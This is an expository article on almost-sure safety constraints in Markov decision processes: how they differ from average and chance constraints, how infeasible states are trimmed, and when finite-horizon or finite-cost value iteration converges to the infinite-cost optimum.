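# Almost-sure safety constraints in Markov decision processes and their reduction to finite-cost problems

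## Safety constraints that must hold with probability one

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that makes a series of decisions with partly random outcomes. At each step, the agent observes a state, chooses an action and incurs a cost. The world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. MDPs are a standard tool in operations research and control engineering, and they are the basis of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. In the basic form, the agent's only aim is to keep its total cost low on average.

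Many applications also require some kind of harm to stay within a limit. Usually the limit applies to the average harm over many runs, so individual runs can still exceed it. This is a problem for a plane that has to land, and Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) argue in *Sauté RL* that even a landing that is safe with probability 0.99 may not be good enough. They and others study limits that must hold with probability one, or *almost surely*. Much of this research tries to turn the constrained problem back into an ordinary one by adding the unused part of the limit to the state and assigning a prohibitive cost to exceeding the limit. This cost is infinite in the exact version and finite in the version that a computer can handle.

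In symbols, an MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$, a task cost $c(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible actions, from what the agent has seen so far. If it uses only the current state, the policy is stationary. The agent looks for the policy that solves

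$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

so a cost that falls due ten steps from now counts $\gamma^{10}$ times as much as the same cost today. Some authors maximise a reward instead, which is the same thing with the sign turned round. Without a constraint, and under mild conditions, some stationary policy is as good as any policy with a memory, because the current state already contains everything that bears on future costs. Almost-sure constraints break this property, and most of the technical work goes into restoring it.

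The constraint needs two more ingredients: a safety cost $l(s,a)\ge 0$, which measures the harm done at one step, and a safety budget $d$, the most harm that may accumulate in one run. Write

$$L=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} l(s_t,a_t)$$

for the accumulated safety cost. Sootla and colleagues also allow a discount factor on $l$, but they set it to one for their own method in their experiments, and leaving it out changes none of the arguments below.

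### Three limits on the same total

Since the world is random, $L$ differs from run to run, and "$L$ should be at most $d$" can mean several things. The standard constrained MDP, for which Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the usual reference, limits the average:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[L]\le d.$$

A chance constraint limits how often the total may exceed the budget, with some small allowance $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(L>d)\le\delta.$$

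The almost-sure constraint has no allowance:

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(L\le d)=1.$$

The almost-sure constraint is thus a chance constraint with $\delta=0$. It also implies the average constraint, since a quantity that never exceeds $d$ cannot have an average above $d$. The average constraint is much weaker, because it guarantees only that the non-negative quantity $L$ reaches $2d$ in at most half of the runs. This bound is Markov's inequality, and the average alone gives no tighter one.

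The two kinds of constraint differ only when $d>0$, which allows the agent to do a limited amount of harm. If $d=0$, an average of zero forces $L$ to be zero with probability one, because $L$ is never negative. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) can therefore treat avoiding dangerous states as a special case of both.

A simple gamble illustrates how much the constraints differ. Suppose an action earns a reward and has a safety cost of $K$ with probability $d/K$, and zero otherwise. Its average safety cost is $d$ for every $K$ above $d$, so the average constraint permits it even if $K$ is a million times the budget. A chance constraint permits it only when $d/K\le\delta$, that is, when the possible harm is large enough. The almost-sure constraint forbids it for every $K$ above $d$. McMahan and Zhu prove more generally that optimal policies under average or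 chance constraints can exceed the budget by any amount. A weakness of their construction is that, for large overshoots, the agent incurs the large cost whatever it does, so no policy could have stayed within the budget, whereas the agent can decline the gamble above.

An average can mislead even when transitions are deterministic, as Sootla and colleagues point out, because it is also taken over starting states. A policy may cause a lot of harm from some starting states and offset it by causing little from others.

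A constraint that must hold "almost surely" is slightly weaker than one that must hold on every conceivable run. If a coin decides the transition at every step forever, a run of only tails is conceivable but has probability zero, so the almost-sure constraint doesn't apply to it. In a model with finitely many states, actions, costs and steps, the only runs excluded are those containing something that has probability zero in the model. McMahan and Zhu therefore define the worst cost of a policy as a maximum over the histories that have positive probability.

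To satisfy an almost-sure constraint, the agent needs to know which transitions are possible but not their exact probabilities. The guarantee can fail, however, if the model omits a transition that can occur in the world. The constraint also treats a one-in-a-billion chance of violation the same as a chance of one half. If Gaussian noise can move the agent anywhere in the state space, and some region has at least a fixed positive cost per step, then no policy can satisfy an almost-sure limit on total cost over a long enough run. The constraint therefore suits problems in which the agent can stop the harm with certainty.

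### Five times left, then right

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2022) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. The agent has one state and two actions. "Left" earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and leaves the agent in the same state. "Right" ends the run. There is no discounting, and the limit on damage is 5.

With a single state, a stationary policy amounts to one number, the probability $p$ of going left. The number $N$ of left moves before the run ends then has the distribution $\mathbb{P}(N=k)=p^{k}(1-p)$, with mean $p/(1-p)$. Reward and damage both equal $N$, so under the average constraint the agent wants the mean to be exactly 5, which gives $p=5/6$. (For a general limit $m$ on average damage, $p=m/(1+m)$.) The probability of more than five left moves is

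$$\mathbb{P}(N\ge 6)=\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{6}\approx 0.335.$$

A third of all runs exceed the limit, and about 13% of all runs cause more than twice the permitted damage. One run in six stops immediately and earns nothing.

Under the almost-sure constraint, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. It earns 5 and does 5 units of damage in every run. A stationary policy with any $p$ above zero has a positive probability $p^6$ of going left six times in a row, so the only stationary policy that satisfies the constraint always goes right and earns nothing. The table lists these cases and adds a chance constraint that allows a 1% probability of violation; its entries follow from the formulas above.

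| Constraint (limit 5) | Policy | Average reward | Runs above 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | stationary, left with probability 5/6 | 5 | 33% |
| Chance, $\delta=0.01$ | stationary, left with probability 0.46 | 0.87 | 1% |
| Almost sure | stationary, always right | 0 | none |
| Almost sure | with memory, left five times, then right | 5 | none |

Tightening the average constraint makes violations rarer, but in this example it sacrifices most of the reward before violations disappear. To bring them down to even 1% of runs, a stationary policy has to limit its average damage to 0.87 units, which gives up more than four fifths of the reward (second row).

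The average constraint only partly explains this. "Five times left, then right" also has an average damage of 5 and an average reward of 5, so it is as optimal under that constraint as the random policy. The deciding factor is that, in the theory of average constraints, optimal policies do not need memory. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* establishes that stationary policies are optimal for discounted problems of this type. By a theorem in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, a feasible problem with $M$ such constraints has an optimal randomised stationary policy that needs at most $M$ more actions than a policy without randomness. The left/right example has the same structure, with one constraint and one extra action mixed into its single state. Methods that search only among stationary policies will find the random policy and miss the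 safe one.

With memory, the chance constraint behaves even worse in this example, because it does not penalize further harm once a run has exceeded the budget. Suppose the agent goes left five times, then stops with probability 0.99 and otherwise goes left another 1,000 times before stopping. This policy breaks the limit in 1% of runs and earns 15 on average. Going left more times in those runs would earn more, so there is no best policy.

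Castellano and colleagues also try a version in which "left" does damage only with probability 0.6. The safe rule is still to go left while some of the damage budget remains, then go right. Its reward is now at least 5 in every run and $5/0.6\approx 8.3$ on average. The best stationary policy under the average constraint goes left with probability $5/5.6\approx 0.89$. It has the same average reward, but its reward again varies widely from run to run.

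This version also shows more clearly what the agent has to remember. In the original example the agent only had to keep track of time, since it could go left at the first five steps and right at the sixth without looking at the damage. With random damage, keeping track of time is not enough. McMahan and Zhu use a simpler problem to prove that an agent that ignores its accumulated cost can lose an arbitrarily large amount of value. The problem has one state, two steps and a budget $B$. The first step costs $B$ or nothing, with probability one half each, whatever the agent does. At the second step the agent may take a reward $x$ at a cost of $B$, or pass. An agent that knows its first cost takes the reward whenever that cost was zero, which is worth $x/2$ on average. An agent that knows only the state and the time must always pass, because if it took the reward with any positive probability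 $q$, it would accumulate $2B$ and exceed the budget with probability $q/2$. Its value is therefore zero, so it loses $x/2$ on average, and $x$ can be arbitrarily large.

The agent does not need randomness, however. McMahan and Zhu show that any randomised policy has a deterministic counterpart that earns at least as much and whose worst accumulated cost is no higher. At each history, the deterministic policy picks the most valuable action among those the randomised policy might take. It can therefore produce only histories that were already possible, so the worst accumulated cost cannot increase. Almost-sure constraints thus lead to deterministic policies that depend on history, whereas average constraints lead to randomised policies without memory.

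The agent needs to remember only its accumulated damage, not its full history. The remaining budget is equivalent, and later work adds it to the state. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), by the same four authors as the left/right example, had already taken this approach for discounted rewards, with a limit of $M$ units of damage in any run.

### A limit on the total and a limit at every step

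A budget limits the total harm over a whole run, like a tank of fuel, while a cap limits the harm of each step, like a speed limit. A cap requires that $l(s_t,a_t)\le\xi$ with probability one at every step $t$, for some threshold $\xi$. The agent needs no memory to satisfy it, at least in a finite model. We remove the actions with $l(s,a)>\xi$, then repeatedly remove any action that might lead to a state with no permitted action left, until no such action remains. The result is an ordinary MDP with fewer actions. But a cap cannot express "at most five" in the left/right example, because the agent may go left forever if $\xi$ is 1 or more and may never go left if $\xi$ is less than 1.

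The budget has a step-by-step form of its own, though, and the whole reduction to an unconstrained problem starts from it. Let $L_t=\sum_{k=0}^{t}l(s_k,a_k)$ be the safety cost accumulated up to step $t$. Sootla and colleagues observe that, for non-negative costs, the single condition $L\le d$ is equivalent to infinitely many:

$$L_t\le d\quad\text{for every } t\ge 0.$$

The partial sums $L_t$ never decrease, so none of them exceeds their limit $L$, and if $L\le d$ then every $L_t\le d$. Conversely, if every $L_t\le d$, then $L\le d$. This equivalence holds on each run, so $L\le d$ with probability one if and only if, with probability one, $L_t\le d$ for every $t$.

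Replacing one constraint with infinitely many lets an agent check the new conditions while it acts. At step $t$, it knows $L_t$ for its current run, and any violation is permanent because later costs can only add to the total. The average $\mathbb{E}[L_t]$ also rises towards $\mathbb{E}[L]$, but this helps the agent much less. The average depends on other runs as well as the current one, so excess harm in one run is acceptable if there is enough restraint in others.

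*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) describes a related difference for limits on how often the agent uses each state and action. When the limits apply to expected frequencies, the unique optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, according to which the remainder of an optimal plan is optimal from any point the plan reaches. This problem does not arise when the limits apply to each sample path. Dynamic programming relies on Bellman's principle, so a constraint on each sample path has an advantage even though it is strict.

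The partial-sum argument does need $l\ge 0$. McMahan and Zhu describe a vehicle whose fuel consumption is the cost and whose tank is the budget, with refuelling as a negative cost. Take a tank of 50 litres and a route that burns 60 litres before it reaches a station where the driver adds 30. The final total is 30, well within the budget, but the vehicle ran dry on the way. So the limit on the final total and the limit on every partial sum come apart, and only the latter describes the problem. McMahan and Zhu call it an anytime constraint:

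$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}\big(L_t\le d\ \text{ for every } t\big)=1.$$

When costs can be negative, a limit on the running total at every step still implies the limit on the final total if the number of steps is finite, but the converse fails. If only the final total is limited, a run that goes over budget may still satisfy the constraint, because a later negative cost can bring the total back down. Over an infinite run the total may not exist, because a sum of positive and negative costs need not converge. If negative costs represent refuelling, the accumulated cost must also not fall below zero, because that would mean more fuel than the tank can hold. McMahan and Zhu's extension, which sets both a lower and an upper limit at each step, can handle this.

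### The almost-sure budget among other constraints

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts commonly used constraints into seven forms. The list below uses this report's notation, with $U$ for a set of unsafe states, and omits the discount factors that appear in some of the survey's sums.

| Quantity under the limit | Requirement |
|---|---|
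| Average total safety cost | $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[\sum_t l(s_t,a_t)]\le d$ |
| Average number of visits to unsafe states | $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[\sum_t \mathbf{1}(s_t\in U)]\le d$ |
| Probability of ever entering an unsafe state | $\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(s_t\in U \text{ for some } t)\le\delta$ |
| Average safety cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[l(s_t,a_t)]\le\xi_t$ for every $t$ |
| Total safety cost, almost surely | $\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(\sum_t l(s_t,a_t)\le d)=1$ |
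| Safety cost at each step, almost surely, fixed threshold | $\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(l(s_t,a_t)\le\xi)=1$ for every $t$ |
| Safety cost at each step, almost surely, changing threshold | $\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(l(s_t,a_t)\le\xi_t)=1$ for every $t$ |

Most of the literature constrains the average total, for which the survey lists more than twenty algorithms. It lists only two for the almost-sure total, both by Sootla and colleagues. Wachi and colleagues expect almost-sure constraints to give more safety and usually less reward, and say the choice depends on the application. That seems right as a general rule, although the left/right example shows that an almost-sure constraint can be met without losing any reward. Reward is lost when the only profitable actions carry a small chance of a large harm, as in the gamble above. Sootla and colleagues concede that their criterion can be too restrictive for some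 uses.

The survey also asks which forms contain which others. It concludes that the almost-sure total is a special case of the almost-sure limit at each step with changing thresholds. The argument sets the threshold for step $t$ equal to the budget that remains when the step begins:

$$l(s_t,a_t)\le d-\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}l(s_k,a_k).$$

Moving the sum to the left-hand side gives $L_t\le d$, the partial-sum condition once more. (The survey's lemma as printed stops its sum one step too early, but the proof needs the version given here.)

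The algebra is correct, but the conclusion holds only if the survey's definitions are read generously. The survey defines the changing-threshold form with a fixed number $\xi_t$ for each step, whereas the remaining budget depends on what has happened in the run. Fixed thresholds don't work in the left/right example with random damage. If they allow damage at six or more steps, six units of damage can occur. If they allow it at only five, the agent can go left at most five times and earns at most 5, while the policy that tracks its damage earns 8.3 on average. The survey also defines a policy as a function of the current state, and in this example such a policy can satisfy an almost-sure budget only by always going right. Both problems are resolved if the state includes the remaining budget, because the threshold and the safe policy are then functions of the state.

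## Infinite costs and the limit of finite horizons (1970s to 1992)

Once the state includes the remaining budget, an almost-sure budget requires that the agent never enter a forbidden set of states, those where the remaining budget is negative. Control engineers studied this kind of requirement decades before it appeared in reinforcement learning, because they wanted to know whether a controller could keep a machine within a given region of states forever, despite disturbances. Bertsekas (1972) pointed out in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* that this is equivalent to an optimisation problem in which a run costs zero if it always stays in the region and infinity if it ever leaves.

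The same device works when there is also a task cost. Let $X$ be the set of allowed states, suppose that $0\le c\le c_{\max}$, and define

$$c_\infty(s,a)=\begin{cases}c(s,a) & \text{if } s\in X,\\ +\infty & \text{if } s\notin X.\end{cases}$$

A policy that enters a forbidden state with any probability $p>0$ then has an expected cost of at least $p\cdot\infty=\infty$. A policy that stays in $X$ with probability one has an expected cost of at most $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that minimises its expected cost will therefore satisfy the constraint with probability one from every state where this is possible, and the optimal value is infinite exactly at the infeasible states. Bertsekas also noted the drawback that a small deviation incurs the same infinite cost as a large one.

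The difficulty is in computing the optimal value. Write $V$ for the optimal value of this infinite-cost problem and $V_N$ for the finite-horizon value, the lowest expected cost when only the first $N$ steps count. The usual method, value iteration, starts from $V_0=0$ and repeats

$$V_N(s)=\inf_a\Big\{c_\infty(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{N-1}(s')\Big\}.$$

The Bellman equation is the same formula with $V$ on both sides. If costs are bounded, the costs after step $N$ contribute at most $\gamma^N c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so $V_N$ approaches $V$ as $N$ grows. This bound fails when costs can be infinite, because a violation after step $N$ adds an infinite cost however large $N$ is. Since costs are non-negative, $V_N$ still rises with $N$ and never exceeds $V$, but its limit might be less than $V$.

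### Staying safe for n steps and staying safe forever

Bertsekas studied systems in which the next state depends on the current state, the control and a disturbance. He assumed a known set of possible disturbance values, but no probabilities. In a finite MDP, requiring a constraint to hold for every possible disturbance is equivalent to requiring it almost surely, because the possible next states are those with positive probability.

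For any set $Z$ of states, let $R(Z)$ contain the states in $Z$ from which some action is certain to keep the next state in $Z$. Applying $R$ to $X$ $n$ times gives $R^n(X)$, the set of states from which the agent can stay in $X$ for $n$ more steps. Let $R^*(X)$ be the set of states from which it can stay in $X$ forever. Bertsekas proved that if $R^*(X)$ is nonempty, it is the largest subset $Z$ of $X$ with $R(Z)=Z$. The agent needs no memory to stay in such a set, since in each state it can take any action that keeps it there. In a follow-up note on convex stochastic problems, submitted later in 1972, he stressed that dynamic programming is defined only on this feasible region, so one has to find the region before optimising within it.

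The natural way to find $R^*(X)$ is to compute $R^n(X)$ for larger and larger $n$. Every state in $R^*(X)$ belongs to all of these sets, but a state can belong to all of them without belonging to $R^*(X)$. Bertsekas gave a deterministic example on the real line in which the controller can keep the state in the region for any number of steps fixed in advance, but there is no starting point from which it can do so forever, because no single control law works for every number of steps.

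The following MDP has a similar defect. In the starting state, the agent picks any whole number $m\ge 1$ and moves to a state labelled $m$. After that it has no choices, and the label falls by one at each step until the agent reaches the state labelled 0, which is forbidden. All costs in allowed states are zero.

For every horizon $N$, the agent can pick $m\ge N$ and will not fail within $N$ steps, so $V_N=0$ at the start. But every choice of $m$ leads to certain failure, so $V=\infty$. The infinite-horizon value therefore can't be determined from the finite-horizon values, which are all zero. Discounting doesn't help, because $\gamma^{m}\cdot\infty$ is still infinite. The region $R^n(X)$ consists of the starting state and the labels above $n$. Only the starting state belongs to all these sets, and no action keeps the agent there, so $R^*(X)$ is empty.

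Yu (2014), in *On Convergence of Value Iteration for a Class of Total Cost Markov Decision Processes*, sets out the theory of non-negative costs, in which functions may take the value infinity. In this theory, the optimal value $V$ still always satisfies the Bellman equation and is its smallest non-negative solution. More generally, if a function $J\ge 0$ is at least as large as the right-hand side of the equation with $J$ in place of $V$, then $J\ge V$. In the integer example, $V=\infty$ everywhere is a solution, but the limit of the finite-horizon values is not. That limit is 0 at the start and infinite at every label, so the left-hand side at the start is 0 while the right-hand side is infinite.

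Applying one more step of value iteration to that limit would therefore give the right answer. Maitra and Sudderth developed this idea into "transfinite" value iteration, which continues past the limit, takes another limit, and so on through the countable ordinals. They showed that it always reaches $V$ when costs are non-negative, and Yu extended the result to some problems with costs of both signs. The obvious problem with computing $V$ this way is that the first limit already takes infinitely many steps.

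Value iteration can also start from above. For non-negative costs, Yu and Bertsekas prove that it converges to $V$ from any starting function $J$ with $V\le J\le \kappa V$ for some constant $\kappa\ge 1$, and Yu generalises this result. In the infinite-cost problem, however, such a $J$ must be infinite at every infeasible state and finite at every feasible one. Choosing $J$ therefore requires already knowing which states are feasible, which is the harder half of the problem.

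### Why finite or compact action sets are enough

In the integer example, the agent can postpone failure only by picking ever larger numbers, so it needs infinitely many actions. Suppose instead that each state has finitely many actions, and take a state $s$ that belongs to every $R^n(X)$. For each $n$, some action at $s$ keeps the next state in $R^{n-1}(X)$. Since there are finitely many actions, one of them must do so for infinitely many $n$, and therefore for all $n$, because the sets only shrink. This action keeps the next state in the intersection of all the sets. The agent can then stay there forever, so the intersection equals $R^*(X)$. The argument works even if there are infinitely many states.

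The task cost needs only a small addition. Let $V_\infty$ be the limit of the $V_N$, and let $a$ be an action that attains the minimum in value iteration at $s$ for infinitely many $N$. Going to the limit along those $N$ gives

$$V_\infty(s)=c_\infty(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V_\infty(s').$$

So $V_\infty$ is at least the right-hand side of its Bellman equation, which takes the infimum over all actions. By the property of non-negative costs given above, $V_\infty\ge V$. Since $V_N\le V$ for all $N$, we also have $V_\infty\le V$, so $V_\infty=V$.

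With infinitely many actions, no single action need recur, but in a compact set some subsequence of the actions converges. The limiting action is the natural candidate for staying safe forever. For this action to keep the state safe, the set of state-action pairs that are safe for $n$ steps has to be closed, so that a limit of safe pairs is itself safe. Bertsekas assumes that these sets are non-empty and compact from some $n$ onwards. He proves that $R^*(X)$ is then non-empty and equal to the intersection of the sets $R^n(X)$, and that any open set containing $R^*(X)$ contains all $R^n(X)$ from some $n$ onwards. The assumption holds, for example, when the next state is a continuous function of state and control plus a disturbance, the region and the control set are compact, and the sets $R^n(X)$ don't become empty.

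Compactness alone is not enough, as we can see by relabelling the actions in the integer example as $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots$ instead of $1,2,3,\dots$. This set is not compact because its limit 0 is missing. If we add an action 0 that lets the agent survive forever, the start becomes feasible and the finite-horizon values are correct. If action 0 instead leads to immediate failure, the action set is compact but the finite-horizon values are as wrong as before. The outcome jumps at 0, because actions close to 0 postpone failure for as long as we like, while action 0 doesn't postpone it at all. We therefore also need some kind of continuity to rule out such jumps.

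### Trimming a finite model

For a finite MDP, these ideas give an algorithm that finds the feasible states exactly:

1. Start with the set of all allowed states.
2. Delete every state in which each action has a positive probability of leading outside the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

The remaining states are the feasible ones, and in each the agent may take any action that keeps it within this set with probability one. Every round but the last deletes at least one state, so there is at most one more round than there are allowed states. The trimming procedure is the same one used earlier to remove actions under a per-step cap. It is also used to compute many "shields", which block unsafe actions while an agent learns. Trimming leaves an ordinary MDP with bounded costs. In the left/right example with the remaining budget included in the state, trimming deletes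 no state, because the agent can always go right, but it removes "left" once the budget is zero.

A car approaching a wall illustrates the rounds. Its state is its distance from the wall and its speed, which is at most 3. At each step the driver either keeps the speed or reduces it by one, and the car then moves forward by the new speed. It crashes if the distance becomes negative. The first round deletes the states (0, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 3), from which the car crashes at the next step whatever the driver does. The second round deletes (2, 3), because braking leads to (0, 2) and keeping the speed causes a crash. The third round deletes nothing. A car with speed $v$ is thus feasible if its distance is at least $v(v-1)/2$, which is its braking distance.

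Now suppose the brakes fail with probability 0.01 at each step, leaving the speed unchanged. The first round also deletes (0, 1), since the car may fail to stop. The second round deletes (1, 1), the third deletes (2, 1), and so on, until only states with stationary cars remain. If the driver of a car at speed 1 and distance 10 brakes at every step, the car crashes only if the brakes fail eleven times in a row, which has probability $10^{-22}$. The algorithm still deletes this state, because an almost-sure constraint rules out any positive probability of a crash.

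### How long a horizon is long enough

Trimming also tells us how quickly the finite-horizon values converge. Let $K$ be a number of steps within which every infeasible state can fail under any policy. In other words, whatever the agent does from an infeasible state, it has a positive probability of being in a forbidden state during the next $K$ steps, counting the current step as the first. A forbidden state fails within one step, and a state that the algorithm deletes in round $k$ can fail within $k+1$ steps. The car with reliable brakes therefore has $K=3$. In a finite MDP such a $K$ always exists, and for all feasible states and all $N\ge K$ we have

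$$0\;\le\; V(s)-V_N(s)\;\le\;\frac{\gamma^{N-K}c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The lower bound holds because costs are non-negative. For the upper bound, let $s$ be a feasible state and $\pi$ a policy that is optimal over $N$ steps. Since $V_N(s)\le V(s)<\infty$, this policy has zero probability of entering a forbidden state within the horizon. It also has zero probability of being in an infeasible state at any step $t\le N-K$, because from there it would reach a forbidden state with positive probability by step $t+K-1\le N-1$, making $V_N(s)$ infinite.

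At step $N-K$, then, the agent is in a feasible state with probability one. Let it follow $\pi$ up to that point and then switch to any policy that stays safe forever, which costs at most $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ from then on. This combined policy is feasible, so

$$V(s)\le \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-K-1}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\frac{\gamma^{N-K}c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\le V_N(s)+\frac{\gamma^{N-K}c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

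At infeasible states, $V_N$ and $V$ are both infinite as soon as $N\ge K$, so there is no error at all.

Without a constraint, the bound would have $\gamma^N$ in place of $\gamma^{N-K}$. The bounds differ because a policy that is optimal over $N$ steps can be unsafe near the end. For example, the driver has no reason to brake if the horizon ends before the car reaches the wall. The difference has little effect on accuracy when $K$ is small. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $c_{\max}=1$, the bound guarantees an error below 0.1 for $N\ge 688+K$, so the car needs a horizon of 691 steps instead of 688.

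The argument also applies to an agent that plans over $N$ steps, takes only the first action and then plans again. If $N\ge K+1$, the first action always leads to a feasible state, so the agent stays safe forever even though each plan may end in an infeasible state. In the integer example no such $K$ exists, because the agent can survive for any finite number of steps from the infeasible starting state.

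### Unbounded costs and the theorems of 1992

Many control problems have continuous states and costs with no upper bound. In the linear regulator, for instance, the next state is a linear function of the current state and control plus noise, the cost is quadratic in the state and control, and the control can be any vector. Hernández-Lerma and Muñoz de Ozak (1992), in *Discrete-Time Markov Control Processes with Discounted Unbounded Costs*, proved convergence for a class of discounted problems that includes the linear regulator. Sootla and colleagues later applied the 1992 theorems to the safety budget.

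The theorems rely on lower semicontinuity. A function is lower semicontinuous if its value at each point never exceeds any limit of its values nearby. It may jump down at a point but not up, and it attains its minimum on a compact set. A cost that is finite and continuous on the allowed states and infinite elsewhere is lower semicontinuous if the allowed set is closed. For example, the set is closed if the remaining budget must be at least zero, but not if it must be above zero. The table lists the assumptions and their purpose.

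| Assumption | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The cost is non-negative and lower semicontinuous | Finite-horizon values rise with $N$, and a limit of cheap actions is not suddenly expensive |
| In each state, the actions that cost at most $r$ form a compact set, for every number $r$ ("inf-compactness") | Minimising actions exist and cannot run off to infinity, even if the action set is unbounded |
| The expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state is continuous in the current state and action | The expected future cost is lower semicontinuous if the value function is |
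| Every action available in a state is a limit of actions available in nearby states | The optimal value is lower semicontinuous in the state |
| For every starting state, some fixed policy has finite cost | The optimal value is finite |

By the first theorem, these assumptions imply that the finite-horizon values $V_N$ rise to the optimal value $V$, which is the smallest non-negative, lower semicontinuous solution of the Bellman equation. They also imply that an optimal stationary policy exists, and that a stationary policy is optimal if and only if it picks a minimising action in every state.

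The main step in the proof is to exchange a limit and a minimum. For a rising sequence of functions $v_N(s,a)$ that are lower semicontinuous and inf-compact,

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\min_a v_N(s,a)=\min_a\lim_{N\to\infty}v_N(s,a).$$

In the integer example, the left-hand side is 0 at the start and the infimum on the right-hand side is infinite. The proof is again to take a minimising action for each $N$, choose a convergent subsequence, and show by lower semicontinuity that the limiting action does at least as well for every $N$.

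The last assumption, that $V$ is finite, fails in safety problems with infeasible states, where the value is infinite, but convergence does not need it when the compactness and continuity assumptions hold. The limit and minimum can then still be exchanged. If the left-hand side is infinite, there is nothing to prove, and if it is finite, the minimising actions lie in a compact set. This agrees with the results that Yu reports for non-negative costs, which give convergence under finite or suitably compact action sets without requiring $V$ to be finite. Hernández-Lerma and Muñoz de Ozak warn that convergence may fail if $V$ is not finite, and the integer example seems to confirm this, but that example also violates inf-compactness, because all the infinitely many choices at the start have zero immediate cost.

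However, the argument has a gap elsewhere, because the fourth assumption does not quite achieve its purpose when actions are unbounded. Suppose the state $x$ and action $a$ can be any non-negative numbers and the cost of a single decision is $(1+a)\,|1-ax|$. This cost is continuous and inf-compact, and all states have the same actions. Its minimum over $a$ is 0 for every $x>0$, attained at $a=1/x$, but 1 at $x=0$, so the minimum is not lower semicontinuous in $x$. The best action grows without bound as $x$ approaches 0, which the assumptions prevent only for a fixed state. If all states share one compact set of actions, as in many safety problems, this cannot happen and the argument is sound.

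The second theorem of Hernández-Lerma and Muñoz de Ozak concerns bounded costs instead of bounded horizons. If bounded costs $c^1\le c^2\le\dots$ rise to $c$ and satisfy the first two assumptions, then the optimal values of the corresponding problems rise to the optimal value for $c$. The bound and the horizon may also grow together, with the $n$-th step of value iteration using the cost $c^n$. An obvious choice is $c^n=\min\{c,n\}$, which satisfies the assumptions if the action sets are compact. If they aren't, inf-compactness fails, because every action then costs at most $n$.

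This is the earliest result here that points towards replacing an infinite cost with a large finite one. It does not cover that step, since the cost $c$ in the theorem may be unbounded but must be finite for each state and action. It also needs compactness. For example, an agent might make a single choice of a whole number $k\ge1$, after which it fails forever with probability $1/k$ and is otherwise safe. If failure costs infinity, every choice has infinite expected cost, and value iteration reaches this value after two steps. If failure costs $n$ per step, the expected cost is $\gamma n/(k(1-\gamma))$, which approaches zero as $k$ grows, so the optimal value is zero for every $n$ and never approaches infinity. This example has only three states, so a finite state space does not guarantee the right limit when the cost is cut off, although it does when the horizon is cut off.

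Approximations from above are less reliable. Policy iteration starts from some policy, computes its cost, switches to the actions that look best given that cost, and repeats. Hernández-Lerma and Muñoz de Ozak show that the costs decrease to a solution of the Bellman equation, but this solution can be larger than $V$. It equals $V$ if its discounted expected value at step $n$ tends to zero under every policy, which always holds when costs are bounded.

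### Problems without discounting

Discounting has so far ensured that a safe policy with bounded costs has a finite total cost. It also makes distant steps unimportant. Without it, value iteration can fail even with one state, two actions and no randomness, as Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, demonstrate. The agent can stay where it is at no cost or pay $b>0$ to end the run. Staying forever is optimal and costs nothing. The Bellman equation, however, is

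$$J=\min\{J,\,b\},$$

and every number up to $b$ solves it. Value iteration gives the right answer if it starts from zero. From any other number up to $b$ it stops immediately, and from a number above $b$ it moves to $b$ and stays there. With a discount factor the equation would be $J=\min\{\gamma J,b\}$, whose only solution is 0.

The cause is zero-cost loops. The classical theory excludes them by assuming that some policy ends the run with probability one from every state, and that every stationary policy that does not do so has infinite cost from at least one state. With compact action sets and suitable continuity, value iteration then converges to the optimal value from any starting function. The "blackmailer's problem" shows why compactness matters. The agent demands an amount $u$ with $0 < u \le 1$ at each step, and the game ends with probability $u^2$ after each demand. Always demanding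 $u$ earns $1/u$ on average, so a smaller demand is always better and no stationary policy is optimal.

Bertsekas and Yu offer two remedies. The first adds a small cost $\delta>0$ to every step. Policies that never end then have infinite cost, while the cost of each policy that does end changes only slightly. As $\delta$ goes to zero, the optimal values converge to the lowest cost among stationary policies that end with probability one. In the example, this limit is $b$, not 0. The method is suitable if the run has to end, but it does not find the overall optimum.

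The second remedy does find it if all costs are non-negative. Bertsekas and Yu transform the problem into an equivalent one that meets the classical conditions, so that value iteration works from any starting function. In a finite MDP, we can remove the zero-cost loops by treating every action with a positive cost as forbidden and trimming as before. From the remaining states, the agent can avoid all further costs forever, so their optimal value is zero and we can merge them with the end of the run. Any policy that now fails to end must incur a positive cost again and again, because otherwise the states it circles through would have been merged. In the one-state example, the state merges with the end, which gives the correct value of zero.

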